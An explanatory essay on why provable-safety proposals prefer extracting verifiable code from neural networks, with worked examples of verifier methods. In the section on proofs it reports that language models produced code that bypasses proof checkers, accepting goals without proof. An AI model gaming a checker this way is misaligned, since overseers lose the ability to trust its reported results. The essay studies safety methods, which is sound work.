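# Why provable-safety proposals prefer extracting code from neural networks to verifying the networks directly

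## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and what does it mean to verify code taken from it?

Neural network verification means trying to prove statements about what a trained network will output. It grew out of formal verification, which does the same for ordinary programs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces such proofs back to Alan Turing, who showed in 1949 that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right number.

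Some AI safety researchers want advanced AI to run only if a mathematical proof shows that it meets a stated requirement. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, made the best-known proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They would turn what a trained network has learned into ordinary code, prove that the code rather than the network meets the requirement, and then run the code.

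Direct verification means proving a statement about the trained network, using its weights. Code distillation means turning what the network has learned into an ordinary program, which people then verify and run in place of the network.

### A network is a fixed function

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list of numbers. For an image classifier, the inputs are the brightnesses of the pixels and the outputs are scores, one for each possible label. Between the two lie layers of simple units called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a constant, adds up the results together with one more constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A very popular activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

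ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Albarghouthi uses it in about the smallest network possible, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), which has one input and one output. The network returns 7 for an input of 3 and 0 for an input of −2.

The constants (here 2 and 1) are the network's weights. Training adjusts them little by little until the outputs on a large set of examples are good. They no longer change once training ends, so *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a network as a function with a vector of constant parameters. Anyone with the weights can compute the output for any input, but people usually cannot explain why the weights produce the behaviour they do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process, and that in almost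 all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

### Testing many inputs, and proving something about all of them

Suppose somebody claims that the small network above never outputs more than 2.9 when its input lies between −1 and 1. A tester tries −1, 0, 0.5 and 0.9 and gets 0, 1, 2 and 2.8. Every test passes, but the claim is false because every input above 0.95 breaks the limit. For example, an input of 0.96 gives 2.92.

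We can prove a weaker claim, that the output is never more than 3. If x is at most 1, then 2x + 1 is at most 3. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged, so the output is also at most 3. This short proof covers infinitely many inputs, and we don't have to run the network on any of them.

Ordinary software has the same problem with tests. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) notes that test cases can typically show that a bug is present but not that bugs are absent, and cites the Shellshock vulnerability, which went undiscovered in the Bash shell for 25 years. Testing every possible input is rarely feasible. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be about 10^236 different images.

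### What a property is

The statement to be proved, called a property, has the form "for every input in this set, the output satisfies this condition". The set is the property's input domain. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) formalizes the problem as whether Ψ(N(x)) holds for every x that satisfies Φ, where N is the network, Φ is the input condition and Ψ is the output condition. A counterexample is an input that satisfies Φ but whose output breaks Ψ. In the false claim above, the input domain is the interval from −1 to 1, and 0.96 is a counterexample.

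ACAS Xu, a much-studied example from aviation, is a set of 45 small neural networks that issue turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores every possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. One property that researchers check is meant to ensure that the system does not overreact to distant aircraft. In every situation where the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and flying slowly while the aircraft itself is flying fast, the score for "do nothing" must stay below 1,500.

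The most-studied property is local robustness: no small change to one given input changes the network's answer. Take one particular image c of a handwritten 7. The network should still read a 7 if the picture is slightly brighter or darker. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, Albarghouthi writes the property roughly as

for every image x with |x − c| ≤ 0.1 at each pixel, class(f(x)) = class(f(c)).

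Equivalently, the score for the right label stays above every other score throughout the neighbourhood. This property is local, so a proof for this 7 covers this 7 and its near copies, but implies nothing about a 7 in somebody else's handwriting. The same idea applies to text. A film review should still count as positive after "delightful" becomes "enjoyable", though somebody has to define which sentences count as near copies.

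Neither example comes close to stating that the network is *correct*. Turing could compare his routine with the mathematical definition of a factorial, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "picture of a cat". Albarghouthi calls full correctness an unrealistic goal for deep learning, since people train networks on such tasks because they cannot write down what the tasks entail. Researchers can instead choose particular properties to prove, meaning things the network should or should not do. Albarghouthi is among those who think that choosing the right properties is harder than proving them.

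### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to prove the property or find a counterexample by computing limits on the network's values. It returns one of three results, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1 for proved, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for inconclusive.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. A verifier that never declares anything proved is sound but useless. A complete verifier may take a very long time, since the formal definition in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires only that the time be finite. That paper also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine, which is comparatively easy to check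 by running the network on them.

In practice, verification tools have limited time to reach a result. Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), where each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong result.

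### The two routes

| Step | Direct verification | Code distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train a network | Train a network |
| 2 | Write down a property | Extract a program from the network, or have an AI write one |
| 3 | Give the network and the property to a network verifier | Write down a specification for the program |
| 4 | Get a verdict: proved, counterexample or inconclusive | Search for a proof that the program meets the specification |
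| 5 | If proved, deploy the network | Confirm the proof with a proof checker |
| 6 | | Deploy the program and leave the network out |

Direct verification can go wrong at every step after training. The property being verified may leave out what matters. The verifier may run out of time before it reaches an answer. It may also have a bug and report a proof when a counterexample exists. Such an error is hard to notice because, as *SoundnessBench* (2024) observes, nobody can readily test a verifier's claim of success if no other tool can find a counterexample. Even a correct proof may not hold at deployment. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but Ladner and colleagues note that running a network involves rounding, so an output very near the limit can land on the wrong side of it. When the verifier finds a counterexample, however, the method has worked, because the developers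 learn that the network lacks the property and can retrain it or hold it back.

For programs, the counterpart of a property is a specification, which states in a formal language what the code requires of its inputs and what it must deliver. A program verifier looks for a proof that the code meets the specification. Dafny is a programming language with such a verifier built in, while in Lean the author (human or AI) writes the proof in a language that a machine can check. A proof checker is a small program that confirms each step of a finished proof. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but checking one is quick, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker written in only 300 lines of Python. Under their plan, AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker. They call the result proof-carrying code, meaning software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification.

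### Getting a program out of a network

Program verifiers work on programs whose variables and steps mean something to whoever writes the proof. A long list of weights has no such variables or steps, so a person or a machine has to work out what the network is doing and express it as code. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies a network's weights and its activations (the values its neurons take when it runs) to find out what algorithm the network computes. Sharkey and colleagues describe the usual procedure as reverse engineering in three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The algorithm may not be one a person would use. Researchers who took apart a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, found that it used a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents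 numbers by waves.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automated the whole path from network to code for simple tasks. One of its networks learned to add binary numbers. It processes the digits in order and keeps its memory as a few continuous numbers. When the researchers plotted 10,000 of these memory states, the points fell into four tight clusters, matching the four possible values of two bits. One bit was the digit to output and the other was the carry, as in addition on paper. Once the memory is represented as two bits, look-up tables can describe the network's behaviour completely. The method then searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables and writes them as Python.

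The alternative is to have an AI write the code. An AI might describe in code how it performs a task, much as a physicist can write down the law that a thrown ball obeys. Or it might start from a specification alone and produce a program with a machine-checked proof, which Bursuc and colleagues call vericoding. The proof shows only that the program meets the specification, so the program need not resemble anything inside a neural network or retain what an earlier network learned. Code distillation needs either interpretability or an AI author of this kind to produce a program that can be verified.

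### Where code distillation can fail

Extraction may yield no working program. Michaud and colleagues obtained one for 32 of 62 tasks, after dropping every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. Code is harder to extract from transformers, the networks behind today's language models. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) explain that a standard transformer often stores many features in overlapping directions, so no single neuron represents any one feature. They extracted Python from a transformer only after designing one that keeps its variables separate. In late 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box* described the field's research as confined to toy models and small fragments of larger networks.

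The extracted program may also give different outputs from the network on some inputs. A proof about the program would not show this, because the proof does not cover the network.

The next step is the proof. Using language models from 2025, Bursuc and colleagues succeeded on 82% of specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and 27% in Lean. The models also produced code that would bypass the checker, for example by including a command that makes it accept the goal without proof, and the researchers had to screen for this.

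A valid proof can still prove the wrong thing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, illustrate this with a program that should return the largest number in a list. Suppose the specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 then passes, and for the list 5, 3, 7 it gives a verified wrong answer. Or the code may carry no statement of its purpose at all. When the same researchers reproduced an earlier code-writing method with Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples on one set of programming problems, and 94.7% of the accepted samples had no condition on the output. Dafny had confirmed such things as that the code would terminate. It had not confirmed that the code solved the problem. (They blame the practice of reporting a bare acceptance rate, not the method they reproduced.)

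*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) stresses that code, specification and proof can each fail while the others are fine. It cites results for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 189 small tasks in Lean. The model got the code right 72.6% of the time and the specification 52.3% of the time, but completed the proof in only 4.9% of cases.

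## What reasons do the advocates give for preferring code?

Tegmark and Omohundro focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They assume that some of these systems will be hostile, or will work for hostile people, and that a capable enough system may find and exploit any weakness in its safeguards. Unlike testing, a proof can rule out such weaknesses, at least for the requirement it covers, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

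The advocates support the demand for proof with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation the axioms allow can be proved from those axioms. A computer has only finitely many possible states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.

This argument gives no reason to prefer code, though. A trained network running on a digital computer also has finitely many states, so its true properties have proofs too. Running the network on every possible input would count as a proof but would take far too long, even for small images. The reasons for preferring code must therefore be practical: how hard the proofs are to find and check, and what people lose by giving up the network.

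The plan still uses neural networks for much of the work. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the production of proof-carrying code into four jobs. Machine learning discovers the algorithms and knowledge, since learned translators, image generators and chatbots already outperform anything people know how to program. People write the specification with help from AI, starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. AI then writes the code and the proof, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider the two hard jobs. But they expect that the finished product, powerful proof-carrying code, "will generally not be neural networks", a prediction they call controversial.

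### Messiness and size

The advocates give up on direct verification because, they write, the insides of language models appear "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". They give this reason in a single clause, do not define "messy", and cite no attempt to verify a language model.

The messiness of neural networks is a separate obstacle from their size. A sorting program can handle a list of a million entries, yet a proof about one pass through its loop covers every pass. The ACAS Xu networks are small, but nobody designed any of their neurons to stand for anything. A faster verifier would help with size. Messiness matters only for proofs that depend on understanding the network, and some don't, such as the short proof about max(0, 2x + 1), which required no idea of what the network is for.

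Another passage in the same paper makes the messiness claim harder to defend. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the objection that nobody could realistically prove things about very powerful and complex AI systems. They agree that people couldn't, but reply that a powerful AI would find the proofs. Such an AI might also find proofs about networks, though. To rule that out, they would need a reason why proofs about programs are easier to find, and the closest they come to giving one is their observation that large programs come in parts.

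### Programs come in parts

A formal proof is a string of symbols, so finding one means searching through possible strings, and the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. With only two symbols, a proof of length 2n is one of 2^(2n) candidates. If the proof splits into two halves that an AI can find separately, the AI has to search only 2^n + 2^n candidates. For n = 20, that reduces the search from about 1.1 trillion candidates to about 2.1 million.

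Tegmark and Omohundro think programs are well suited to formal proof because programmers already write them as collections of small functions, and good programmers have an informal argument for why each function works. An AI could prove each function correct and then combine the results. It could also keep a library of functions with their proofs, so nobody has to prove the same thing twice.

The arithmetic leaves out the work of deciding where to split the proof. Splitting it in two helps only if someone has found a statement that the first half should prove and the second half should use. In a program, that statement often comes from the design. For example, a sorting function should return its list in order, and a proof about the code that calls it can rely on this without examining how the function works. Networks are divided into layers, but nobody has specified what the fortieth layer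 should pass to the next. This seems to be the strongest reason for preferring code, because it identifies something trained networks usually lack that programs usually have. However, it applies only to programs with sensible parts, and an AI could write a program that is as hard to divide as any network.

### Proofs are cheap to check

Checking a finished proof involves no search. The small checker that Tegmark and Omohundro mention, for a proof system called Metamath, runs in time proportional to the proof's length. People would need to understand only the specification and the checker, and would not need to trust the AI that found the proof. An operating system could also record which proofs it has checked, so that each program has to pass only once.

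The advocates cite progress in proving Metamath's theorems as evidence that AI can handle the search. An OpenAI system proved 56.5% of them in 2020, and a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022.

All this applies to any proof. If a network verifier produced a step-by-step proof, a small program could check that too. Ease of checking is a reason to prefer code only if network verifiers cannot produce such proofs, or if the proofs take too long even to read through.

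The same asymmetry also allows people to use AI without verifying it. Tegmark and Omohundro note that people can require even an inscrutable AI to prove that the actions it recommends are safe. A network might propose a DNA sequence, for example, and the synthesis machine would not make it without a valid proof that the sequence meets the safety rules. This arrangement keeps the network in use, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion, where all deployed AGI consists of proof-carrying code.

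### Does replacing the network cost anything?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks succeed because of how they learn, not how they run. A network's output changes smoothly as its weights change, so calculus can show which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. This method doesn't work on Python programs, because changing one character usually breaks the program or makes it do something unrelated, and there are far too many possible programs to search them all.

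This advantage matters only during training. A trained network is one of many ways to carry out a large parallel computation, and ordinary software can be similarly efficient. The advocates therefore expect no loss of performance from replacing a network with verified software that replicates what it does. They even suggest that performance could improve, because networks do worse than older methods at some basic tasks, such as estimating values between known data points when there are few variables.

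This is convincing as a claim about speed, but less so as a claim about ability. Anyone can copy a network's multiplications and additions line by line into an ordinary program and lose nothing, but that program contains the same billions of constants as the network and is no easier to verify. A program short enough to reason about may leave out some of what the network could do. The advocates need a program that is both as capable as the network and easier to verify. An example about filling in values between data points doesn't show that such a program exists for translation or conversation.

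*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes code distillation more modestly, as turning *subsets* of what a machine has learned into verified code, and therefore as a form of capability reduction. Similarly, a physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket can usually program the method, but cannot program how their own brain recognises their mother.

Such a reduction can improve safety. A program that only steers rockets has no hidden ability to persuade or hack, whereas a general-purpose network might. But this benefit is different from having the network's full abilities in verified form, and developers who want those abilities would consider the reduction a drawback.

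### Two ways of getting the code

An AI can write the program itself. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that the AI's own workings need not be transparent for this, since scientists' brains are opaque too. Their 2023 example of a code-writing AI was Meta's Code Llama, which they thought was good enough to assist programmers, although it still made mistakes.

They also raise a problem with this approach. Humans are the only species that can turn their own skills into explicit instructions fairly well, so an AI may have to reach human level before it can convert all of its knowledge into code. In that case, developers would have to build AGI before they could use this method to make it safe, and some researchers think that would be too late.

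The alternative is to have another AI extract the algorithm from the trained network's weights. This automates mechanistic interpretability, and Michaud and colleagues' system for small networks is an early example. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that interpretability researchers can inspect every neuron and every weight, which nobody studying a living brain can do. Because the network does not have to be able to explain itself, this method could in principle work on systems well below human level. In 2023, however, people still did most interpretability work by hand, and Tegmark and Omohundro list automating it among the unsolved problems.

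Both methods require training the original network first, which involves running it. Tegmark and Omohundro also want a global standard for hardware that won't run any code without a proof of compliance, but a powerful network in training would not have a proof that it behaves safely. They say the requirements should match the risk, so perhaps such a network could run under a proof that it is isolated from the outside world, but they don't work this out.

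### The extractable share of a network's knowledge

Two years later, Tegmark returned to the question of how much knowledge an AI could turn into code. His short talk *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025), which the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published in November 2025, proposed that developers should stop planning to deploy their most powerful networks and instead use them to learn new algorithms, then export those algorithms as verified software. Tegmark imagined the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio working out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. People would ask Bengio to program the method and then verify the program, he said, rather than put him on board to steer.

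Tegmark observed that cats can't code, while people can write programs for a modest fraction of what they know. He conjectured that the fraction of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence, so a system close to superintelligence would be very good at analysing what it knows and exporting it as provably safe code. In 2023 the same comparison between humans and other animals had led him and Omohundro to worry that this ability might arrive too late. This time he concluded, more hopefully, that the systems people most need to control would also be the easiest to replace with code.

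The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Cats and people differ in many ways besides intelligence, most obviously in that only people have language. Comparing them also cannot show whether the fraction keeps rising above the human level, which is the range that matters for superintelligence.

Even if the conjecture is true, the amount of knowledge that nobody can extract may still grow. Suppose one network has 100 units of knowledge, of which 10% can be extracted, and a more intelligent one has 1,000 units, of which 50% can be extracted. The amount that can't be extracted has grown from 90 units to 500. Developers who want to use that knowledge would have more reason than before to deploy the network itself.

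Tegmark did not say how to measure the fraction. One could take a set of tasks that a model performs well, ask it to write an ordinary program for each, and count how many of the programs do as well as the model. Repeating this with more capable models would show whether the fraction rises. Tegmark did report that AI's success rate at proving existing code correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year, and he repeated the vericoding success rates from Bursuc and colleagues. But those experiments started from a specification, so they measure how well AI writes and proves programs on request, not how much of a network's knowledge could become a program.

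### Do other advocates insist on code?

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues named a wider family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI". These approaches have three components: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The definition doesn't specify what the AI is made of, so a neural network would qualify if a verifier could produce the proof. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which cites that work, lists distilling learned knowledge into verified code as one of several research directions, alongside formal models of an AI's environment and systems built from smaller verified components.

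Dalrymple also set up Safeguarded AI, a research programme of ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious, high-risk research. The programme originally aimed to build a verified check on AI rather than a replacement for it. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

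The programme has changed considerably since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled plans to fund a specialised machine-learning team because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went instead to tools for formal modelling and proof. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple is now a technical advisor and Nora Ammann directs the programme.

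In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that the change was also made because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, which in practice means verifying a lot of ordinary software. Ammann cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. She also notes that the effort of proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, though she expects AI to change this. Size has therefore been a problem for code as well, even though programs come in parts.

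The programme does aim to cover neural networks in the longer term. Ammann writes that its modelling language must be able to express them, because some systems that people want to verify contain them. Her example is a network that controls a power grid, where an exact proof of stability may be infeasible. She suggests using a certificate instead, a mathematical object whose existence implies the desired property and which is much easier to check than to find.

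The classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system, much like an energy. If the number always falls until the system reaches its target, the system must be settling down. For example, a controller might halve the gap x between a room's temperature and its target every minute. If V(x) = x², the value after a minute is (x/2)² = x²/4, which is smaller than x² unless the gap is already zero. This inequality covers every starting temperature and every later minute, so no simulation is needed.

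For complicated systems nobody can write down V by hand, so researchers train a second neural network to compute it. Somebody still has to show that V falls from every state in the domain. That means directly verifying trained networks over all their inputs, though the networks are often fairly small. This part of ARIA's programme therefore doesn't require code, and it depends on direct verification working at least at that scale.

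Ammann also describes systems that combine a main controller with a monitor that watches for trouble and a backup controller that can take over. A proof of safety can then rely on the monitor and the backup, while the main controller remains an unverified network. A guarantee of good performance would still depend on the main controller, since a system that always switches to its backup could be safe but of little use.

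ARIA would accept verified code, a verified network, or an unverified network with a verified check around it. Of the advocates discussed here, only Tegmark and Omohundro expect code to replace the network as a general rule.

### What evidence would test these reasons?

VNN-COMP had been running for three years when Tegmark and Omohundro published their paper, but the paper cites neither the competition nor any neural-network verifier. Its evidence comes from theorem proving, software verification and interpretability. Tegmark's talk and Ammann's thesis also cite no results on how large a network verifiers can handle. These advocates did not base their case on such results, although the results bear directly on whether anyone needs to replace networks with code.

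They also bear on some reasons much more than others. If verifiers could handle the largest language models, the objection about size would disappear, but the claim that code performs just as well would be just as plausible as before. The table gives findings that would support or weaken each reason. It includes size because that is a natural reading of "messy", although the paper does not state it separately.

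| Reason for preferring code | Would support it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Networks are too large | Verifiers fail on large networks but succeed on programs that do the same job | Verifiers prove useful properties of the largest networks |
| Networks are too messy | Networks of equal size become easier to verify once people know what their parts do | Verifiers succeed without anyone understanding the network |
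| Programs split into parts | The effort of proving a program correct grows roughly in line with its length | Proofs about networks split just as well, or large programs resist splitting |
| Proofs are cheap to check | Proofs about networks are missing or too long to check | Network verifiers routinely produce proofs that a small checker can confirm |
| Replacing the network costs no performance | Extracted programs match their networks and are easier to verify | Programs simple enough to verify do noticeably worse |

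## How does a verifier prove something about a network, and why does the work grow so fast?

Verifiers usually handle a range of inputs at once by computing limits on the network's outputs for that range. If the property holds for every output within those limits, the proof for that range is finished. Otherwise, the verifier has to tighten the limits, which takes most of the work.

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the main methods:

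f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The property is that f(x) ≤ 0.6 for every x from −1 to 1. It is true because the output stays at 0 until x reaches 0, rises to a peak of 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. A person can see this from a graph, but nobody can draw the graph of a network with thousands of inputs. Below, h₁ is ReLU(x) and h₂ is ReLU(x − 0.5), so the output is h₁ − 2h₂.

### Interval bounds

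The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each neuron and passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. ReLU then turns a range from l to u into a range from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

In the example, x lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The value x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. The output is therefore at most 1 − 2·0 = 1. This limit is correct but too high to prove the property, so the result is inconclusive.

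The limit is too high because no input gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 together. If h₁ is 1, then x is 1 and h₂ is 0.5. Interval bounds lose the information that both neurons depend on the same x.

Computing interval bounds takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. The bounds also divide the proof into one part per layer, although nobody designed the layers for this. Each part passes only a list of ranges to the next, so nobody needs to know what any neuron stands for.

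However, such crude bounds lose information at every layer, and the losses multiply. Suppose one layer turns two numbers a and b into a + b and a − b, and the next takes half the sum and half the difference of the results, which gives back a and b. (Adding a constant can keep every value positive, so that the ReLUs change nothing.) If a and b lie between −1 and 1, interval bounds give a range of −2 to 2 for a + b and a − b, and the same range for the recovered a. The range has doubled, although a hasn't changed. After ten such pairs of layers, the range is 1,024 times too wide.

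### Linear relaxation

A verifier can track each neuron as a linear function of the input instead of as a range of values. A weighted sum of linear functions is also linear, so weighted sums are easy to handle. The difficulty comes from ReLU, because its graph has a kink at zero.

A neuron is stable if its range lies entirely on one side of zero. The kink then doesn't matter, because the neuron is either off throughout the domain, with output 0, or on throughout, with its output equal to its input. An unstable neuron is on for some inputs in the domain and off for others, so the verifier has to approximate it.

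Rüdiger Ehlers introduced the usual approximation in 2017, according to *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019). It encloses the kinked graph in a triangle. If z is the value entering the ReLU, with l < 0 < u, and h is the value leaving it, the three sides are

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last side is the chord, the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. The triangle contains every point that the neuron can produce, along with many that it can't, so any limit that holds throughout the triangle also holds for the real neuron. This is called a relaxation because it loosens the rule that h must equal ReLU(z).

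Both neurons in the example are unstable. For h₁, the range runs from −1 to 1, so the chord gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. The output subtracts h₂, so an upper limit on the output needs a lower limit on h₂, and the triangle supplies h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ x − 0.5. Together these give

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2·max(0, x − 0.5)

The right-hand side is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. This is better than 1 but still above 0.6.

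The excess comes from the chord. At x = 0.5 the real h₁ is 0.5, but the chord allows 0.75. The chord's largest error is always at z = 0 and equals −ul/(u − l), which is 0.5 here. If the range were ten times as wide, the error would be 5. Linear relaxation avoids the doubling in the earlier example because it keeps track of a and b, but its errors still compound, because loose bounds on one layer produce larger triangles in the next, which loosen the bounds further.

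Finding the best limit that the triangles allow is a linear programming problem, meaning that it asks for the largest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Solvers for such problems are reliable but slow on large networks. A faster method replaces the two lower sides of each triangle with a single line h ≥ αz, where α is any number from 0 to 1. In the example, this gives

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α

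A straight line is highest at one end of the range, so the verifier only has to check x = −1 and x = 1. Setting α = 0 gives a limit of 1, and α = 1 gives 3. With α = 0.25 the line is flat and the limit is 0.75, the same as with the full triangle. A good choice of α can therefore replace the linear program.

### Branch and bound

If the bounds don't settle whether a property holds, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. Here it can split on the sign of x.

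- If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0. Since x − 0.5 is also negative, h₂ = 0, so f = 0.
- If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x exactly and needs no triangle. The second neuron is still unstable, but f ≤ x − 2·max(0, x − 0.5), which is at most 0.5.

Both limits are below 0.6 and every input belongs to one of the two cases, which proves the property. Two neurons with two states each could have required four cases. Two were enough because switching the first neuron off also switched the second one off, and the bounds proved the property in the other case without another split.

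*Learning to Split* (2025) describes the search as a tree. The original problem is at the root, and each split creates two smaller problems, one with a chosen ReLU on and one with it off. A branch ends when the bounds prove the property there. The search ends when every branch has ended or one yields a counterexample. In the worst case the search fixes every ReLU, but then the network is a single linear function and the remaining problem is easy. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic.

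A verifier can also divide the inputs. With three well-chosen pieces, interval bounds alone prove the property:

| Inputs | h₁ is at most | h₂ is at least | f is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

This works well for one input. Cutting each of ACAS Xu's five inputs into three parts would give 243 boxes, which is manageable, but doing the same to the 784 pixels of an MNIST image would give about 10^374. Verifiers therefore tend to split inputs when there are few of them, and neurons when there are many inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, does both, depending on the network.

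The number of pieces also depends on how close the property is to being false. The true maximum of f is 0.5, so if the property required f ≤ 0.51 instead of f ≤ 0.6, interval bounds would have less room for error and would need six pieces instead of three. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) measure this margin and four other sources of difficulty: how loose the interval bounds are, what fraction of neurons is unstable, how many different linear pieces the network has on the domain, and how many inputs the result depends on.

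### How α,β-CROWN combines the methods

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team now based at the University of Illinois, took first place at VNN-COMP 2026. As Ladner and colleagues note, the best tools in the competition all combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors (GPUs).

The tool first computes linear bounds for the whole network. It then adjusts each unstable neuron's α step by step to improve the bounds, much as training adjusts a network's weights. It uses the same method to tighten the bounds on intermediate layers as well as the output, because tighter intermediate ranges mean smaller triangles later on.

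If this fails, the tool starts to split neurons. A split deep inside the network adds a condition such as "this neuron's input is positive", which doesn't correspond to a limit on any single pixel. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, notes that bound propagation methods generally can't use such conditions. The tool handles them with extra parameters, the β in its name. Suppose the verifier needs an upper limit on −x for x between −1 and 1, and a split has added the condition x ≥ 0. Without the condition, the limit is 1. With it, the verifier can add βx for any β ≥ 0, because βx is then never negative and the upper limit stays valid. The expression becomes (β − 1)x, and setting β = 1 lowers the limit to 0, the correct value. The tool adjusts each β along with the α's.

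These calculations consist mostly of multiplying large matrices, the same operation GPUs perform when training networks. A GPU can bound many branches of the tree at once. For smaller networks, the tool can also pass its bounds to a conventional solver that handles the on-off choices exactly.

Some problems need much more splitting than others. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, that adjusts the α's but never splits. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 true properties that the best tools proved. On a set of malware-classifying networks, it proved 120 of 121.

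### Why the number of cases grows

Each unstable neuron can be on or off, so k unstable neurons allow up to 2^k combinations. Ten allow up to 1,024, and fifty allow up to about 10^15. At a million combinations per second, checking fifty unstable neurons could take a verifier 36 years, and each additional one would double the time. All 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network allow up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

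This growth severely limited early tools. According to Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the dedicated verifiers of the time could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Their own method, also called Reluplex, was the first to prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks. It treats the values entering and leaving each ReLU as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU function. It then fixes these violations one at a time and only occasionally splits a neuron into cases. Many neurons turned out to be irrelevant to the property being proved.

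Many of the 2^k combinations are also impossible. In the worked example, no input switches the second neuron on and leaves the first one off, so only three of the four combinations occur. For a single layer of k neurons with d inputs, the largest possible number of combinations is

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons from k. Fifty neurons with one input have at most 51 combinations. With five inputs they have at most about 2.4 million, and with fifty inputs they can have all 10^15. Deeper networks can have more, but the number of inputs still matters a great deal.

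Experiments support this. Troxell and colleagues found that when the result was sensitive to only a few inputs, the fraction of unstable neurons had little effect on how often verifiers ran out of time. One older set of image problems included seven that could each be proved by at most two of five verifiers. In all seven, the sensitivity was spread over more than 1,000 inputs.

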